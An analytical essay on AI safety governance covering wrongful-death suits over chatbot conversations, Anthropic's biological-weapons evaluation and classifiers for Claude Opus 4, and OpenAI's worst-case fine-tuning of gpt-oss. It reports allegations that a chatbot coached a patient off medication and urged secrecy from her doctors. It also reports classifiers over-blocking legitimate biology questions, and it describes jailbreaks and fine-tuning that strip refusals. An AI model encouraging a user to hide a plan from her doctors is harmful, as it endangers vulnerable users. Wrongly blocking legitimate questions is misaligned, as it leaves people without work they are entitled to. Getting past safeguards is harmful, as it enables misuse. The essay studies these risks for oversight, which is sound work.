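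The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, states in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) that a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design. Courts often consult this summary of American law but don't have to follow it. Under the Restatement, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk should do so rather than leave a significant part of it in place and warn about it. In one of the institute's examples, a worker loses his balance on a garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. A sign told workers to keep their hands and feet away, but it could not prevent a slip, so the manufacturer might still have needed a guard.

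ISO/IEC set out the same order of priority for designers. A usage policy, unlike a warning, does not have to describe any danger. A parent who reads that users are forbidden to use ChatGPT for self-harm does not learn that its safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

These strict-liability tests traditionally apply to products, not services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and if a court agrees, the families could lose their strict-liability claims.

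The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, together with Google, in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot was a service, but the judge refused in May 2025. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge reasoned that the claims arose from features of the app, such as having no age checks and no way to report problems, and not from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The company also argued that the chatbot's messages were protected speech, which the judge was not prepared to accept at that stage.

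Lawyers disagree about how much she decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the ruling as a decision that the chatbot was a product for these claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. They differ partly because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge takes the allegations as true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the app was defective. A ruling by a federal trial judge in Florida also doesn't bind a state court in California.

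### Copyright as a firm limit, medical advice as guidance

On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for her to stop her seizure medication and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. Wan died in February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to a New York Times review of her chats. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that the parents also claim ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

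Their main design argument compares two rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes the complaint: "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The Raines make nearly the same comparison, with suicide in place of medical advice.

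The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could set a firm limit when it chose to, but weaker evidence that the same limit would work for medicine. Software can compare a passage with a known book more easily than it can tell a dangerous answer about a drug from a useful one. By OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, and a ban on all medical advice would block harmless help. A narrower rule against helping users plan to stop a prescribed drug without involving the prescriber would block much less of it. OpenAI would still have to test whether the model followed the rule throughout a long conversation.

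OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was an older one it had since withdrawn. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan is thought to have died. It also said that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and that ChatGPT doesn't replace medical care. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

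The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe without any basis for saying so. They also allege that it moved from one model to the next without enough safety testing, despite whistleblowers' warnings, and they object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. Iowa separately challenges how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. California has also sued over inadequate safeguards in the testing that led to the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that all the leading laboratories face.

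A claim about false assurances may be easier to prove than a claim about a death, because it depends on what a company knew and what it told the public, not on why one person died. The risk of such a claim gives developers a reason to publish the limits of their tests. A company that had written "we have not tested long conversations" would be harder to accuse of deception on that point, though it might still have sold a defective product.

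### What courts have decided so far

The families' lawyers asked in November 2025 for one judge to handle the California cases together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines'. By 1 December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service is still in dispute, and there seems to be no trial date.

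One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the consumer app and, according to Thubron, had stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. If the allegation is right, OpenAI can't blame an older model and will have to explain why the newer restriction failed.

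Court decisions so far have been mostly procedural. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue alongside a state case over the same events. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the two cases raise different questions. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

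The most similar case with a verdict concerns social media. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and on 9 June 2026 the trial judge let the verdict stand. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge, who found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". Meta expects to win on appeal. A chatbot case may turn out differently because the company's own model writes the words, making design and content harder to separate.

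### What the legal tests add to an engineering analysis

A lawsuit lets outsiders demand records that no system card contains. National Law Review expects the families to ask for internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records and messages about known risks, and argues that a company with documented, repeated testing will be in a much better position. Some companies may decide to write less down, because a record of a known hazard can become evidence against them. But under the burden of proof in *Barker*, a company without records would struggle to defend its design.

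An engineer could also overlook what ordinary people expect of the product, which matters under the consumer-expectations test. An analyst may accept that safeguards fail in a small share of long conversations, while the parent of a teenager who uses the app for homework may not know that they can fail at all. Before launch, a developer could ask parents what they think the product does when a child is in danger, and treat any gap between their answers and the test results as a hazard.

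Verdicts would still give developers little help in setting an acceptance criterion. A jury decides whether a design harmed a particular person, not how many failures in 1,000 long conversations are tolerable, and another jury may decide differently on similar facts. National Law Review adds that developers may object to the design-defect test because nobody can trace a given answer to a particular piece of programming. Claimants can avoid part of that objection by pointing to choices that people made, such as the rule against quitting a conversation.

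Lawsuits also take a long time and come after the harm. Fifteen months after the Raines sued, no jury had heard their case, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the model. To collect damages, an injured person must prove what caused the injury, and the company must be able to pay. Lawsuits are therefore a poor safeguard against an AI system that helps somebody start an epidemic, a hazard the developer has to find before anyone is hurt.

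## Claude Opus 4: analysing one biological threat in depth

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published an analysis of whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The main document is Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), and separate reports cover the safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. All earlier Claude models had launched under level 2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 added stronger barriers to misuse and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

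### The threat model

Level 3 was meant for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons because they could have the largest consequences, such as a pandemic. It compared what these people could do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2023.

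Anthropic consulted specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They described a long process that takes knowledge and skill, often fails, and includes at least one step that stops most people. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) therefore assumes that an amateur would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Under this assumption, sustained advice matters much more than a single fact that anyone can look up.

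The assumption might be wrong, because somebody could quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. Anthropic acknowledged this path and said it had no confident view of how likely it was, but left it out of its main analysis. It also kept the details of its threat models private to avoid encouraging attempts. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic chose the right path to analyse.

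### The tests

Staff tested several versions of the model, including some without safety training, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. They compiled the scores of all the versions into a report for the decision-makers. Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that the model is not yet dangerous, but a few could "rule in" a danger.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4's result |
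|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: people write a plan with or without the model | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant extra risk | 2.53 times |
| Deloitte's biosecurity staff question the model over three days | None; the specialists give their judgement | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but critical errors that would have stopped many people |
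| The model completes two long virology tasks by itself | Below 50% rules level 3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one and 72% on the other, scored in different ways |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the threshold, as was the previous model |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Evading the checks of companies that make DNA to order | One complete success | None |
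| Four sets of general laboratory-biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The results are mixed, and some are weak evidence. Anthropic considered the 33 questions unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. The image questions could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safer one, because the previous model had also beaten the experts. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the same thing has happened to most of the published multiple-choice tests in the field.

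The score of 83% was above the 80% threshold that was supposed to rule level 3 in. Anthropic wrote that the results on the two long tasks increased its concern, but it did not treat them as decisive. A company may reasonably refuse to base its decision on one test, but if exceeding the threshold doesn't settle the decision, the threshold is a guide and not an acceptance criterion.

Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. A US government agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only summary results, which the company does not publish. Anthropic also ran tests for level 4, which concerned help for state weapons programmes, and concluded that Opus 4 was far below that level.

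### The uplift trial in full

Most of these tests measure the model alone, but an uplift trial measures how much a person gains from using it. Anthropic argues that the fair comparison is with the internet, the most easily accessible alternative. In this trial, groups of 8 to 10 outside participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

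The internet group scored 25% ± 13 points on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13 points. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched at the same time, scored 42%. Uplift, the ratio of a group's score to the internet group's, was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

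Opus 4 was therefore under the "acceptable" line of 2.8, but the trial was too small to measure the difference reliably. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, a change well inside the margin of error, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the line.

The trial also could not have reached the upper threshold. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score in the other group gives a ratio of only 4, below the 5 that Anthropic associated with significant extra risk. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was out of reach too. The trial could therefore show that a model was probably below the danger level, but hardly that it was above it.

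Few developers had tried anything similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, not for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

### Why "cannot rule out" led to stronger safeguards

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the level 3 threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy requires the higher safeguards both when a model reaches the threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Opus 4's result of 2.53 was too close to the threshold, so the model launched under level 3 safeguards. Sonnet 4 was clearly lower and launched under level 2.

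Under this rule, Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to add protection, whereas OpenAI, in its review of the GPT-4o update a month earlier, gave good scores more weight than testers' unease. Anthropic's rule makes sense because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Unnecessary safeguards use more computing power and inconvenience some biologists, while missing safeguards might contribute to a pandemic. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and provisional, and said it might relax the safeguards if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

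One team ran the tests and another criticised its report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then made the decision. Outside specialists supplied much of the evidence, but nobody outside the company could have stopped the launch.

### The safeguards and how well they hold

The model's training to refuse is the first barrier. Many people know tricks, called jailbreaks, that get around a model's refusals. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions on a subject, because its threat model involves dozens of questions.

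Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the additional safeguards. Classifiers read each request and each answer as it appears, and block a narrow range of harmful information about biological weapons. Slower and more accurate programs then check conversations for jailbreaks the classifiers missed. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch forums and black markets. To protect the weights, it added more than 100 security controls. One requires a second person to approve access, and another limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model.

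The published evidence on the classifiers comes from four kinds of test:

- In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four of them answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The challenge used chemical questions and an earlier system with larger classifiers than the ones Anthropic launched.
- In automated tests of the system before launch, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of harmful biology questions. On attacks collected from outside testers, they blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system.
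- In a small trial, 24 people with no biology background wrote plans. The group that used a safeguarded model with a known jailbreak did no better than the internet group, while the group with an unprotected model did significantly better.
- In a test of repairs, Anthropic retrained the classifier on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

The small trial is encouraging, but it had eight people in each group and tested one jailbreak. It could have detected only a large difference between the safeguarded group and the internet group.

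Anthropic also estimated the residual risk, expecting an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. These gaps may be of little help to an attacker who needs weeks of advice, but they would greatly help one who can get a usable plan in a day. The estimate is a forecast, and it depends on the same assumption as the rest of the threat model.

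In the repair test, retraining also made the classifier block more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A working biologist might ask questions like these, although the figures come from a retraining experiment and not from the launched product. Most users rarely ask such questions, and Anthropic expected wrong refusals to affect only "a narrow range of traffic". Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, subject to a check of their legitimacy and security. A student working alone would probably find it harder to get one.

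On 14 May 2025, days before the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that the level 3 security standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who already have access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it. Before the change, the footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the same month, pointed out that such policies are voluntary and that the US has no binding rules for the most advanced AI. A company can therefore change its own criterion just before it has to meet it.

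### A trial in a real laboratory

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and Anthropic called written trials much weaker evidence than real-world events. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to make a virus. The investigators did not know which participants had used AI.

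The trial ran without safety classifiers, and the models tested included Opus 4, which Anthropic had just placed under level 3.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, but so few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40% when they chose the size of the trial. They calculated that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

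A pooled analysis of all five tasks, planned after the low success rates became clear, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

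The 1.4 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 2.53, because one is a ratio of success rates in laboratory work and the other is a ratio of marks for a written plan. The trial suggests that a high mark for a plan overstates how much a beginner can do with it. But it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to add safeguards. The company had claimed only that it couldn't rule the danger out, and the trial can't rule out much either, because its range extends to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which limits how closely the trial resembles a real attempt.

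The models were also old by the time the results appeared in February 2026, as Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and more practised users may get further. The result is best treated as a baseline for mid-2025.

Knowledge tests are quick enough to run on every version of a model. A poor score is reassuring, but a high score is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. Specialists who question a model can find the step where it helps most, but they can't estimate how often people would succeed with that help. A planning trial measures how much a model improves people's written plans compared with using the internet alone. Only a laboratory trial measures whether people can do the work, and it takes months and needs far more than 153 participants when success is this rare. A developer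 that launches several models a year has to base its launch decisions on the quick tests and use the slow ones to correct its thresholds afterwards.

### The policy in 2026

The 2025 policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a rewritten version without that commitment. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

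Under the revised pledge, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with admitting the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the earlier promises and that breaking them makes future cooperation between developers harder. Even if Anthropic's argument about competition is right, a condition that depends on what rivals do can't work as an acceptance criterion, because the same model could fail it one month and pass the next.

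The change affects biological weapons less than other risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still promises at least its level 3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The policy now has two thresholds for these weapons. The first, CB-1, is close to the old level 3 threshold and covers significant help for people with a basic technical background to make weapons that already exist in some form. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

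For CB-2, the more dangerous threshold, Anthropic commits on its own to protections at least as strong as level 3, applied to a wider set of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, with safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably.

Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", a policy change listed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). On 9 June, its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The equivalent threshold in the 2025 policy concerned substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes, and the finding about Mythos 5 might well have met it. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic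 was presumably already testing the model when it changed the threshold, so readers should ask for the result under both versions.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* states that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its classifiers. It also states that the company had met its goal of finding at least as much as all the participants in its bounty programme combined, a comparison Anthropic made itself.

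*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written Swedish article relaying the Financial Times, reported on 19 November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The criticism it describes concerned AI that can build its own successors, so the activation may have had nothing to do with biology. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It had kept the option to do this when it dropped the earlier commitment. The pause shows that a company can hold back without a binding rule, but outsiders had no published criterion for predicting it and have none for when it should end.

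### Depth on one threat, and the threats left out

A detailed study of one threat can draw attention away from others. At the launch of Opus 4, the new classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic admitted that its protection was weaker against weapons built in ways it had not focused on, and against threats that need only a little advice. Its staff did test for other harms, including suicide, child safety and cyberattacks. Across tens of thousands of single prompts that clearly broke the usage policy, Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time. Far less work went into these tests than into the biological ones, which drew on a threat model, outside specialists and a trial with human participants.

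Anthropic had several reasons for its choice. A pandemic would be the worst outcome, so it deserved the most effort. Government partners with access to secret information were better placed to test for nuclear risks. The company argued that the burden of guarding against every conceivable path would outweigh the benefit. Narrow classifiers also interfere with fewer legitimate users, and Anthropic thought this would give fewer people a reason to look for a jailbreak.

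These are good reasons for where to start, but they don't show that the list of threats was complete. Anthropic drew up its threat models by consulting experts, and Mylius objected that nobody can be very sure this method has found all the important hazards. Because the threat models are private, a reader can't tell whether the staff considered another severe threat and set it aside or never thought of it. Anthropic could publish a list of the broad types of threat it set aside, with a one-sentence reason for each, which would answer this without helping an attacker.

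## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before an irreversible release

Anthropic could put classifiers around Claude Opus 4 because people use the model through computers that Anthropic controls. OpenAI gave up that control over two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, when it released them as open-weight models in August 2025. Anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Before the release, OpenAI's staff trained a private copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, and then tested that copy.

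### What a developer gives up with the weights

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts, update its filters and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer that publishes the weights can't rely on any of these measures. OpenAI took only days to reverse an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it can't recall gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

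Users can remove the safeguards that come with a downloadable model. If the developer supplies a separate filter, a user can choose not to run it. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model, so the user has to fine-tune it by training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues note that even if a model resisted thousands of steps of this training, the attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Users have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

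After releasing a model's weights, the developer can still restrict its use through the licence. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024 under a licence with a list of banned uses. People who download the model agree to the list, but Meta can't check whether they follow it when they run the model on their own computers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, write that the reports on Llama 3 and Google's Gemma estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the model as released, not what it would do after an attacker fine-tuned it. Wallace and colleagues work for OpenAI, a competitor, and their one-sentence summary of the reports may leave out other tests.

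An adequate analysis of an open-weight model therefore has to cover the versions other people could make from it, and the developer has to finish the analysis before publishing the weights.

### OpenAI as the attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it.

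They simulated this attacker in two stages. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which almost eliminated its refusals without making it less capable. Then they trained one copy on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on computer-security competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software. They used OpenAI's best training methods and never released the resulting models. They did not try to maximise the model's ability to speed up AI research, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the level of concern and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

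For comparison, OpenAI used its closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; the released model scored 0 because it refused |
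| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two, and about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the other open models |

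Some of these differences are too small to mean much. On the know-how questions, Wallace and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that o3 scored 1.2 points higher. The two figures seem to come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss. On four further tests that SecureBio helped run, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

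Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. On professional-level competition problems, the fine-tuned copy scored 3 percentage points below o3, and in five simulated networks no model completed an attack unaided. The original model did not refuse these tests, so OpenAI gained nothing by removing refusals. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level problems. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker targeting a live system would risk being noticed.

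The comparison with other open models was stricter on gpt-oss because OpenAI did not fine-tune the others. Fine-tuning would probably have raised their worst-case scores and narrowed gpt-oss's lead. Other limits could make the results look too reassuring. The training data were fairly small, the tools were simple, and OpenAI did not try training the model on the biology texts it had filtered out of the original data. The tests also measured the model's knowledge, whereas High is defined in terms of uplift. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not reflect how easy a model is to run. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single powerful graphics card, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

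### The decision rule

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

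Both questions served as acceptance criteria because the answers could have stopped the release, but OpenAI did not publish the scores that would have counted as a yes. Wallace and colleagues describe the final judgement as "a holistic process". When outside reviewers pressed OpenAI on this, it replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

The margin below the High threshold was also thin. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was one of the reviewers, described o3 as close to the threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss came close to o3 in biology. In July 2025 OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Anthropic had relied on stronger safeguards for Opus 4, but OpenAI could not do the same because attackers can remove safeguards from an open model. A more cautious approach would have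 been to delay releasing the weights or not release them at all.

### What outside experts recommended

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. In a later account of its external testing, OpenAI explained that the fine-tuning took too many resources for outsiders to repeat. The reviewers sent 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, built the test with unpublished procedures, updated an old virology test, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It also clarified what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

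OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- One was to let the model generate several answers and pick the best one in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little from repeating it everywhere.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it gave a signal that no other test did.
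- The third was to measure how much an open model could help by answering the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the result would say little about truly malicious ones.

The second refusal matters because it kept ProtocolQA, which according to METR (2025) was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A test that every model fails helps the argument that no model has reached High. OpenAI may still have been right to keep it, and o3 also fell short of the experts on the new test with unpublished procedures. But without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell how much the conclusion depends on these two tests.

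METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of these as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR was broadly satisfied with how OpenAI handled the urgent items, except for the missing criteria. But its review was narrow, because OpenAI considered only advice it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, and removed one reference to a confidential draft at the company's request. It says this did not change its conclusions.

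### Adding little to what is already open

OpenAI's second question is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a strong argument for release, because an attacker will choose the best tool available and could still have used Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2 if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss. Withholding it would also have denied a useful model to researchers who study how models work internally. General capability scores support OpenAI's argument. On the Epoch AI index, which combines many tests of ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below DeepSeek R1 at 142.2 and Qwen 3 Thinking at 145.8, although the margins of error overlap.

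The argument gets weaker when each developer uses it in turn, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose that experts score 54% on a test, the best open model scores 40%, and every developer accepts a release that adds no more than three points. After five releases, the best open model could score 55%. Each developer could honestly call its contribution small, yet together they would have taken open models past the experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that small increases in risk can compound into a large total. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise open-weight developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

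OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but the baseline changed when Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study. OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Under a rule that considers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available, a developer whose model looks too dangerous can wait for a rival to release something similar and then publish the same model.

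A developer can correct for this by measuring the increase from a fixed date as well as from the latest rival, and by setting an absolute limit that no rival's release can move. OpenAI's first question set a limit of this kind. Such a limit is harder to apply when another company has already published a model above it. Holding back then prevents little harm by itself, but if every developer releases for that reason, the limit no longer restrains anyone. That reasoning also depends on a systematic comparison with existing alternatives, which most evaluations still lack, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

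### How far open models trail closed ones

That framework would match the effort to how a model compares with the best closed ones. Models beyond the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and those well below it would get lighter checks. Developers would therefore need to know how far behind open models are:

- For general ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its estimate in October 2025 had been about three months.
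- For hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in earlier internal tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from 16 October 2026, of six to seven months.

An open model's lag behind closed models is a poor measure of its safety, because closed models keep improving. If they become dangerous, an open model half a year behind could be dangerous too and still qualify for lighter checks. Comparisons also go out of date quickly. In January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, about level with o3's 147.3. The index doesn't measure biology in particular, but a developer could no longer assume that open models trailed o3.

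### What developers have published since

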